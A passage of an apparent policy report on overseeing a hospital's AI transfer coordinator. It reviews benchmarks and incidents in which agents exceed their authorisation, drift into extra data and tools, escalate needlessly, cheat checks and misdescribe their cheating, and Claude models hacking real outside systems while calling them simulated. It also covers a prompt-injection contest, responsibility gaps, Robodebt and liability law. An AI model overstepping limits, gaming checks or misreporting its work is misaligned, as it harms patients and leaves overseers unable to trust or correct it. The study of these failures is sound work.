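Agents from different institutions can also use up a shared resource while each stays within its own limit. For example, a burns hospital on the border between two regions might have fifteen free beds, and each region's coordinator might be allowed to reserve up to eight. If both reserve as many as they can after a factory fire, they take every bed and leave none for patients who come to the hospital directly.

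*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains why the second problem is harder to solve. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can set rules for the whole system. For example, a single health authority could have its gateway count every reservation at the burns hospital. When several organisations are involved, none can control the whole system alone, so the two regions would need to agree on a joint limit and on who enforces it. On the open internet there may be no common authority. Racioppi's design does not yet resolve conflicting quotas between organisations.

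### Fixed rules and AI-based checks

Instead of relying on fixed rules, an institution can have a second AI model judge whether each proposed action is acceptable. Such a model might flag an action that shares a diagnosis with an ambulance firm that does not need it, even if no written rule covers the case. It might also miss the same problem the next day because the wording was different.

Fixed rules are usually faster, though the published figures come from different systems and are not directly comparable:

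| Check | Typical time per check |
|---|---|
| FORGE, fixed rules | Under 1 millisecond (median) |
| Ibrahim and Li, chain of delegation | Under 7 milliseconds (median) |
| Uchibeke, fixed rules | 53 milliseconds on a server, 174 on a local computer (medians) |
| AI-based screening, according to Uchibeke | 50–200 milliseconds |

The last two rows come from *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026). Uchibeke's company develops the fixed-rule system he tested, and his server figure excludes network travel time. Ibrahim and Li used artificial data. In their largest tests, a few very slow checks made the average check take about twice as long as it did without agents.

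These differences hardly matter for the health authority. If the coordinator takes 3,000 small steps a day, even 200 milliseconds per step adds up to ten minutes of computing spread over the day. At a broker that sends thousands of orders a second, the same delay would rule out an AI-based check.

Reliability matters more to a hospital. Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. They often persuaded the model, but under the strictest rules no transfer went through. The contest shows that fixed rules can still work when the model has been persuaded, but because those rules set the agent's limit at zero dollars, it didn't test whether an agent can do useful work under them.

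Software that applies its rules consistently can still produce wrong results. *ActPlane* (2026) compares several kinds of check on the same 190 recorded runs of AI agents. Fixed pattern-matching rules led to the correct result in 45.3% of the runs, an AI filter in 48.4%, and a system that tracked the flow of information in 48.9%. The difference between the fixed rules and the AI filter was only six runs. The scores also depend on how well somebody translated the written policy into rules and whether the agent corrected its course after a refusal, so the low figures do not mean that the software misapplied its rules half the time. They do suggest that a hospital should test its rules on realistic cases before relying on them, however simple the rules look.

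The two kinds of check work best together. Fixed rules can enforce limits that the authority can state exactly, such as permitted tools, totals and expiry dates. An AI-based check can then review the actions that pass for problems of purpose and relevance. The authority should let the AI-based check block an action or refer it to a person, but never approve one that the fixed rules forbid, so that the check's mistakes cannot widen the mandate.

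Those mistakes would still take up managers' time. If the AI-based check wrongly referred 2% of the coordinator's 3,000 daily steps, managers would receive 60 needless referrals a day, or five hours of work at five minutes each. Checking only the 200 final proposals would reduce that to four referrals, or twenty minutes. The authority could then extend the check to the few other steps where a judgment about purpose matters most, such as messages that leave the hospital.

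## Whether AI agents stay within their limits

The gateway cannot check some limits, such as those on why the coordinator reads a record, so the institution depends on the coordinator to respect them. To test whether agents respect such limits, researchers leave forbidden actions technically possible and count how often agents take them.

### Overstepping an instruction

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a test called AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases in which an agent went further than its principal had asked. For each case they wrote an "authorization contract" with three parts:

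A = (I, C, O)

I is the principal's instruction, C lists the results that count as completing the task, and O lists the actions the instruction did not authorise. In one case, a user asks an agent to find out why some code will not compile and to consult an online forum. C is a report of the right fix, and O includes posting on the forum from the user's account. In one run the agent did both, and its post contained sensitive code. For the transfer coordinator, I might be "find a bed for this dialysis patient", C a reserved bed on a ward with a dialysis unit, and O any message pressing a ward to discharge someone.

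Zhang and colleagues then created 286 tasks in ten fields, including healthcare and finance, by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The pressure might be a vague instruction, a forbidden shortcut that saves several steps, or a malicious command hidden in a document. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

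The agents breached their authority in 19.2% of the runs. Rates for each combination of model, effort and harness ranged from 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol breached its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. A health authority therefore has to test the whole product it buys, because a result for the underlying model may not carry over to the product.

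More reasoning barely changed the overall breach rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The effect differed by model, however. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. Agents breached in 19.1% of the runs they completed, almost exactly the overall rate, so a board needs evidence on breaches separate from evidence on task completion.

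In comparisons between matched tasks, agents breached their limits about as often when the forbidden action did direct harm (17.9%) as when it did not (20.8%), a difference that could be chance. They breached them more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under a malicious command (17.6%). Protecting the coordinator from hackers would therefore not be enough. Ordinary pressure, such as a ward manager writing that everybody would be grateful for a free bed by noon, may be a bigger problem.

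These rates include only the forbidden actions that Zhang and colleagues had listed, so agents may have overstepped in other ways. An AI model counted the violations, although its judgments matched a human judge's on 97 of 100 runs. Because the tasks were based on known failures, the average task probably leads agents to overstep more often than the average hospital transfer would.

### Tempting shortcuts

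An agent may also exceed its authority simply because more access looks useful. Suppose a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact record. The record is enough to write the email, but the agent also searches private customer histories and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, call this "authorization drift" and distinguish four kinds, to which the hospital examples are additions:

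- *Data:* the coordinator reads a patient's psychiatric history to arrange a transfer for a broken hip.
- *Tools:* it uses the staff rota system, which the task does not call for.
- *Scope:* after finding the bed, it starts rearranging the ward's other patients.
- *Time:* it keeps checking the patient's record after the transfer is over.

The Authorization Drift Benchmark contains 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and an attractive shortcut. The permitted steps return details that make the shortcut seem like a natural next step, but the agent gets no instruction to take it. Six of the 13 models tested completed more than 90% of the tasks, and these six drifted in 43% to 61% of runs.

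That result comes from a stress test and does not measure the rate in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times on each of two models, and normally kept it only if a model took a planted shortcut in at least two of the eight attempts. One of those models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest drift rate of all, perhaps partly because its own failures had helped select the tasks.

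The agents could usually have avoided drifting. For 86% of the tasks, at least one of eight models finished the work without crossing a boundary, though this does not prove that every model could have. A human reviewer judged the permitted routes workable in only 70% of a sample of 20 tasks, so some of the drift may come from tasks with no good alternative.

Collecting too much data was the most common kind of drift, and it usually happened early in a task. The gateway can prevent some of this by opening only one patient's summary at a time. A more elaborate remedy is to separate planning from carrying out the plan. When Cao and colleagues put Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a framework that does this, its drift fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of drift-free runs in which it completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%. The model may have drifted less partly because it did less.

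### Whether asking first helps

In AuthorizationBench, agents could question a simulated principal. They did so before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. They breached their authority in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and field.

These results do not show that asking prevents breaches, because the agents chose when to ask. A task with an obvious boundary might both prompt a question and be easier to do properly, so runs with questions would contain fewer breaches even if the answers had no effect. In addition, of the 313 breaching runs in which the agent asked something, the agent asked its first question only after the first breach in 214, too late to prevent it. To find out whether asking helps, researchers would have to require a question in some runs, chosen at random, and prevent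 it in the others.

The simulated principal was also unusually reliable. It always replied and was instructed to refuse any forbidden action the agent proposed. A duty manager who has already handled dozens of requests that night might approve one.

Needless questions are also a problem. In *DiscernBench*, Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) tested whether models know when to comply with a request, refuse it or escalate it. They took 600 situations from sources such as aviation accident reports and emergency management records, and worded each request in four ways, for example as urgent or as an order from somebody senior. Eight models decided the resulting 2,400 cases under three arrangements. In the first, the model decided alone. In the second, one specialist agent advised it on policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight. In the third, three specialists each took one of these subjects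 and discussed any disagreement before a final model decided.

| Arrangement | Needless escalation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides alone | 3.8% | 59.1% |
| One specialist advises | 15.8% | 59.9% |
| Three specialists advise | 28.3% | 55.5% |

Splitting the judgment among three specialists produced far more escalation and slightly worse decisions. One reason is that the final model often gave too much weight to a single cautious specialist. Mistral-Small-24B followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time, but a lone recommendation to comply only 0.2% of the time.

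If 150 of the coordinator's 200 daily transfers are routine and it needlessly escalates 3.8% of them, managers would have about six to review, which would take half an hour at five minutes each. At 28.3%, they would have 42 to review, which would take three and a half hours and leave less attention for the cases that need it.

These percentages may not apply to a coordinator bought today. Sheshanarayana and Magar tested old models, such as Gemini 2.5, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and ran each combination only once. All three specialists also had to look for reasons not to comply, so a team with a specialist who spoke for the patient waiting for a bed might escalate less. The effect also varied widely between models, with needless escalation rising from 7% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but staying at zero for Llama-3.2-3B. A zero is not necessarily good, because a model that never escalates anything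 would also score zero.

### Cheating and break-ins

Agents can also cheat by passing a check without doing the work it is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. If the health authority scored the coordinator on completed transfers, it might mark a transfer as complete before the patient had a bed. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a tracker that compares models on this and other risks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

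In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real.

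Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its task was to break into the chat application of a fictional company, and it found a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it, then downloaded and altered user records. Anthropic replayed parts of this run with small changes to see what would have stopped the model:

| Change to the record | Replays in which the model acted on the real company's system |
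|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was long established | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, mostly reading only |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This model responded to clear statements about its authority and ignored evidence about the consequences. This partly supports writing prohibitions out in full, as the draft mandate does by adding that the coordinator "may do nothing else". The instructions in all four incidents left out which systems the exercise covered. But agents in the other tests crossed clear limits, so stating limits clearly is not a complete remedy.

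Anthropic also asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation. It said yes 75% of the time, but when the researchers then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always said it had no authorisation. An institution could therefore require the coordinator to name the clause that permits each unusual action, and have the gateway or a manager check that the clause applies.

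Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and extra safeguards are in place. This is a developer's judgment of its own product, although Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator, access to investigate. A hospital coordinator has no reason to hack anything, but it could make the same kind of mistake as Opus 4.7 if it found a patient with almost the same name as the one it was assigned and assumed that its task covered his record.

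### Whether breaches rise with capability

The clearest evidence that better models breach more comes from Cao and colleagues. These are six of their 13 models:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% |
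| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% |

This is partly because a model that achieves little has few chances to overreach. Llama-4-Maverick drifted least but failed nearly three quarters of the tasks. The pattern disappears among the top three models, which completed almost the same share of tasks but differed by 17 percentage points in drift. The largest of the three drifted least.

Other tests show no consistent relation between a model's capability and how often it breaks its limits. In AuthorizationBench, the completion rate did not correlate with the breach rate across the 24 combinations, but most combinations completed about 95% of the tasks, so there was little variation to compare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating in hacking exercises tried to cheat at least sometimes, with no clear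 trend as models became more capable. AISI concludes that the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on cheating.

The newest results are consistent with that. Some of the most capable models available have the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker, while other recent models cheat in more than half of the scenarios. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models took those actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in this test.

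An agent therefore needs some ability before it can overstep, but beyond that point its training and harness seem to matter more than its capability. The vendor's next model could be safer or more dangerous, which is another reason for the mandate to lapse when a new model makes the last tests misleading. Each breach may also do more damage, even if breaches become no more frequent, because AISI expects more capable models to find ways of cheating that are more harmful and harder to detect. The authority also should not rely on the coordinator to report its own breaches, since models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them about it.

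### Why the rates differ

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's scenarios but exceeded its authority in about 20% of its AuthorizationBench runs. Both figures can be right because the tests measured different behaviors and gave the model different opportunities to misbehave.

| Source | What counted | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | An action outside the principal's instruction | Tasks based on known failures, with nothing to block a breach |
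| Cao and colleagues | Access or work beyond the permitted boundary | A tempting shortcut in every task |
| Gray Swan | Passing a check without doing the task | Scenarios in which cheating was possible |
| Anthropic | Entry into real outside systems | Instructions to hack, with the internet left open by mistake |

We cannot calculate a rate from Anthropic's incidents. The company found the seven runs again when it searched about 481 million transcripts, but it deliberately searched far more than hacking exercises, and we cannot learn from most of those transcripts what a model would do if it could reach a stranger's computer. The seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, whereas Zhang and colleagues set a limit of five minutes, so their test would miss problems that develop over hours of work.

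None of these tests measures how often agents overstep in ordinary work, which is what a hospital wants to know. User complaints come closer to everyday conditions. *Babysitting AI Agents* classifies 6,623 failures that people described on the discussion site Reddit. Agents acted outside the task in 7.5% of them, took a consequential step without asking in 4.2%, and asked needlessly in 1.2%. The study did not count tasks that went well, so these figures don't show how often agents fail. In a survey for the same study, users rated the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, so complaints probably miss some of the breaches that matter most.

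### How small rates add up

A rate that looks tolerable for one task can be intolerable over a day. If *p* is the chance of a breach in one task, the chance of at least one breach in *n* tasks is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the best combination in AuthorizationBench, the chance of a breach per task (p) is 10.5%, so the chance of at least one breach in ten tasks is 67%. The table applies the same formula to other rates. The 4.1% and 0.8% figures are cheating rates from Gray Swan's tracker, used only as examples of lower rates.

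| Chance per task | At least one in 10 tasks | At least one in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 19.2% | 88% | Almost certain |
| 10.5% | 67% | Almost certain |
| 4.1% | 34% | Almost certain |
| 0.8% | 8% | 80% |

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan makes the same point about cheating and says the rate should be very close to zero. To keep the chance of a breach at or below 5% on a day with 200 transfers, the health authority would need a coordinator that breaches its mandate in no more than about one transfer in 3,900.

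The calculation assumes the test rate applies to real work. Hospital transfers may offer fewer temptations than test tasks, and the gateway would stop some attempts. If it blocked 90% of them, the breach rate would fall from 10.5% to about 1%, and the chance of at least one breach in ten tasks from 67% to 10%.

The formula also assumes that every task carries the same risk and that a breach in one task doesn't change the chance of a breach in the next, which is doubtful for similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of a breach, about 47% of these sets of three would have contained at least one. The actual figure was 24.3%, because agents tended to breach repeatedly on some tasks and never on others. For ten nearly identical transfers, the chance of at least one breach could therefore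 be much closer to 10.5% than to 67%.

The average number of breaches does not depend on whether they occur independently of one another. At a breach rate of 10.5%, 200 transfers a day would produce an average of 21 breaches, whether these were spread over all kinds of patients or nearly all involved patients who need an escort. The second pattern is easier to correct, since the authority could block one action or rewrite one clause.

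It also affects how the authority should test a coordinator before use. To show with 95% confidence that breaches occur in fewer than one transfer in 3,900, the authority needs about 11,700 practice transfers without a breach. Software can simulate that many, but repeating one easy transfer 11,700 times would prove very little. The practice cases have to vary as much as the real ones, and some should include the vague instructions and handy shortcuts that led agents to overstep in these tests.

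## Who answers when a delegated decision goes wrong

Even a coordinator that had passed 11,700 practice transfers could later make a harmful mistake. Suppose it sends a dialysis patient to a hospital whose dialysis unit is closed for repairs. The duty manager approves the transfer, and the patient waits nine hours for treatment and ends up in intensive care. His family asks who is responsible, which could mean any of four things:

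- *Who caused the harm?* The coordinator's choice and the manager's approval both contributed.
- *Who is to blame?* Blame requires a person who did something wrong without a good excuse. If the manager could not have known about the closure, she helped to cause the harm but is not to blame for it.
- *Who has to explain?* The medical director may owe the family an account of what happened even if she did nothing wrong.
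- *Who has to pay?* The health authority, the vendor or an insurer may owe compensation even if nobody is to blame.

An institution that settles only the last question can pay the family without anybody telling them what happened.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. People normally answer for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it follows, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that traditional ways of assigning responsibility do not cover them.

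One reply is that people can be responsible for a harm if they could foresee its kind, even if they could not foresee the particular case. A dog's owner cannot predict which visitor it will bite but is still responsible for letting it loose. A hospital board that knows how often agents overstep their authority in tests cannot call a breach unforeseeable, even though nobody could have predicted which patient would be harmed.

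Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that the supposed gap depends on too narrow an idea of responsibility, and that responsibility takes several flexible forms in practice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the problem is real, and in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) they distinguish gaps in blame, in moral explanation, in public accountability, and in people's readiness to prevent harm.

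John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps may be welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the burden of making it. A doctor might be relieved not to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed. But the family of the patient who did not get it would have no human decision-maker to question.

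Matthias's argument is most convincing when applied to blame. Sometimes a coordinator will make a mistake that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, and then nobody is to blame, as with many ordinary accidents. Even then, somebody can still owe an explanation or compensation.

### The moral crumple zone

The opposite problem is that one person gets too much of the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the institution behind it.

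One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

The duty manager is in a similar position. Her name is in the log, so the family's lawyer will probably find her before finding whoever limited her to five minutes per case. If the authority had tested its oversight before relying on it, as Green recommends, it would know whether she had a realistic chance of noticing the closed unit.

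The design of a human overseer's screen may affect how responsible they feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and participants had up to seven seconds to pick one. An AI greyed out the responses it considered unsafe, which left some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants then rated their own responsibility.

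Participants with a single option felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had understood less and had less influence on the crash. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. However, only the single option improved accuracy, so the design that prevented the most mistakes also made people feel least responsible. Participants could always reject every option, but they did so in under 2% of decisions.

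The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how much others would blame them, and nobody was in real danger. It is also unclear whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI, because the abstract reports no change in how they rated the AI's responsibility, but the detailed results show a difference between having one option and having six.

Together with Elish's argument, the result suggests that a manager who sees only one hospital on her screen could feel little responsibility for a transfer and still take the blame for it. Showing her a second, plainly unsuitable hospital would not help. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which make oversight look real without giving the overseer any influence.

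### Robodebt

The two public failures below are among the best documented, and neither involved a modern AI agent. The first is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that began in 2015 and recovered welfare payments from people the government suspected of under-reporting their wages. It followed fixed rules, and the royal commission that investigated it called the automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

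The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The system would assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had correctly reported earning nothing. Unless she could show otherwise, it would treat her as owing money, even though by law her entitlement depended on her actual income in each fortnight.

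Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 files a year and asked employers for details when necessary. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the automated scheme sent 20,000 notices a week from September 2016. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters and told its officers to direct people to the website. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had processed.

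Ministers had authorised the scheme. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, agreed to its development in February 2015 on the basis of a paper mentioning advice that the law would have to change. The next month, a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was necessary. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

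Several outside bodies could have stopped Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but accepted the department's position. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but the draft was never finalised or acted on. The government changed course only in November 2019, after advice from its Solicitor-General and a court challenge.

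The commission found that it was apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) imply that about 81% of the scheme's roughly 1.15 million reviews came after that.

*Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 of them and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. A class action brought another A$112 million. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Claimants who want an individual assessment will start to receive this money in mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the scheme's national launch.

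Taxpayers bear these costs. The government elected in 2022 said former ministers bore "ultimate responsibility" for the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because the admissible evidence was insufficient. Wilson and Brown's *'Grossly disappointing'* takes its title from a victim's reaction to that decision.

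### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and treated dual nationality as a risk factor, as Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports. Software helped choose which applications officials examined. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed high-risk applications did not learn why the model had scored an application highly, so they could not check the reason for suspecting a family they had the power to investigate.

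Software did not cause most of the damage by itself. Under the official reading of the law, parents could lose their whole allowance over a small mistake, and the highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whom the tax office ordered to repay €1,500 a month, more than the wife earned. Penalties raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though that figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal.

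By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on redress, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to parliament. Victims received about €40,400 on average after a full assessment.

The redress operation made its own mistakes. It turned down 14,805 parents at a first check and later recognised them as victims. Judges ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 79% of those deadlines.

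The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), blamed all three branches of government. It found that the cabinet and parliament had fallen short, that the agencies had acted unlawfully and that the courts had failed to protect people. The cabinet had already resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax office. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021, a payment from one public body to another.

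Here blame spread so widely that few individuals had to answer for a particular decision, whereas Elish's theory might suggest that it would fall on the nearest official. The parents had borne the consequences from the start.

### What carries over to AI agents

A current AI model might have prevented some of Robodebt's errors, because it could notice that a student's wages stopped in December and ask her about it. It could also make mistakes that are harder to predict than a fixed formula's. Robodebt involved no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, since anyone who understood the averaging could foresee its errors. The scheme continued for four years even though there were people to blame.

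The Australian department corrected individual debts without changing the rule behind them, and that weakness would matter just as much with an AI coordinator. If a family complains and the duty manager finds a bed closer to home, the health authority should also check whether the same clause in the coordinator's mandate has sent other patients too far away.

The Ombudsman relied on the body it was investigating to give an honest account. An auditor of the coordinator should therefore receive the original logs, not only a summary from the staff who run it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving anyone affected by an automated decision a clear route to review, giving independent experts access to the systems' rules, and giving a body the power to audit such systems.

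It also wanted the public service commissioner to be able to investigate former heads of agencies. The health authority has a smaller version of this problem, because its medical director may have left by the time a pattern of harm becomes visible. The authority's records should show who held each role when the board approved each version of the mandate.

### Actual and apparent authority

Both governments had to pay for decisions that broke the law. An institution may likewise have to honour an act that its own mandate forbids. In the law of agency, an agent acts for a principal. The agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has authorised, expressly or by implication, and *apparent authority* to do what the principal has led an outsider reasonably to believe is authorised.

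The coordinator's mandate allows it to spend up to €500 on a journey. Suppose a fault in the gateway lets it book an €800 ambulance from a firm whose similar bookings the authority has paid for all year. The firm has never seen the €500 limit and could argue that the authority's past payments made the booking look valid. The authority could avoid the dispute by telling its suppliers in writing that bookings over €500 need a manager's code.

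The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, so the coordinator is not an agent in the legal sense. Courts can still attribute its acts to that person. The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which binds nobody until a country adopts it, offers countries a rule under which the other party to a contract may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

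Public bodies sometimes have more protection than companies. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government insurer's local agent told farmers that it would cover their reseeded wheat, although the insurer's regulations excluded this. The US Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay. Under such a rule, the ambulance firm might have to bear the loss.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that a passenger could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket, but linked to a page saying that the discount did not apply after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

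*Moffatt* is weaker support for apparent authority than people often assume. The tribunal relied on a different legal ground, finding that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its information. The chatbot had also only answered a question, not bought or booked anything, and the decision does not bind other courts. But the ruling makes it harder for an institution to argue that its software is responsible for itself.

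A later American case could extend responsibility to the vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him. A federal court in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. The court treated the company, not its software, as the agent, and did not decide whether the software had discriminated. If other courts follow this reasoning, a vendor whose coordinator chooses hospitals could not avoid liability merely by calling itself a supplier of tools.

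### The EU's new product liability rules

The dialysis patient might also sue the vendor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly covers software, including AI systems and software that runs on the vendor's own servers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries must write it into national law by that date.

The patient would have to prove that the coordinator was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the vendor was careless. Courts can order the vendor to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or a causal link once the patient has shown that it is likely. The vendor can try to rebut the presumption.

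If the vendor put the coordinator on the market in October 2026, before the new rules start, the 1985 directive applies, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software on its own. But a substantial modification after the new rules start, which can include a major software update, counts as a new product. The health authority could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the coordinator outside the vendor's control. Ordinary changes to settings that the vendor provides for users to adjust probably would not count.

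The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not qualify by themselves. If the coordinator sent a patient without relatives seventy minutes away, the directive would give him nothing unless the journey injured him. It also would not have covered the false debts themselves in Australia or the Netherlands. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to bring, so these claims still depend mainly on other national and EU law.

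### Strict moral answerability

Compensation does not tell a family what happened. Baum and colleagues argue that somebody should owe them an explanation even if nobody was at fault. They call this *strict moral answerability* and build it on the work of Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors. The argument has three steps:

1. Certain roles bring a duty to guard against certain harms, as a surgeon must guard against harm in an operation.
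2. A person who deploys an AI agent fulfils this duty by writing, checking and revising the normative agenda under which it works.
3. If a harm of that kind occurs, the people whose interests the role protects may demand her reasons, whether or not she did anything wrong.

"Strict" comes from criminal law, where some offences require no intention or negligence. Here it applies to the duty to answer, not to punishment. The medical director could justify the transfer by showing that it was right on the evidence. She could excuse it by admitting that the agenda had a gap and showing that she could not reasonably have known. She could also reply that the harm fell outside her role or that the coordinator did not cause it. If none of these is true, she should acknowledge the failure or apologise.

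The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for an act only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. The director had no such opportunity when the coordinator picked the wrong hospital. Kiener replies that the director had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. This resembles tracing a drunk driver's responsibility back to the decision to drink, except that the director may have done everything right.

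### Four failures and who answers for them

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways this kind of oversight can fail. They assign failures of specification and inspection mainly to the principal, and failures of translation and compliance to the provider. Any of the four could have sent the dialysis patient to the closed unit. This report added the people in the table to their account.

| Failure | What went wrong | Who answers |
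|---|---|---|
| Specification | The mandate required a ward that "offers" dialysis but did not require the unit to be open that day | The medical director |
| Translation | The mandate required an open unit, but the software could record only whether a hospital had one | The vendor's head of product |
| Compliance | The coordinator had the rule and the closure notice but booked the bed anyway | The vendor's chief engineer |
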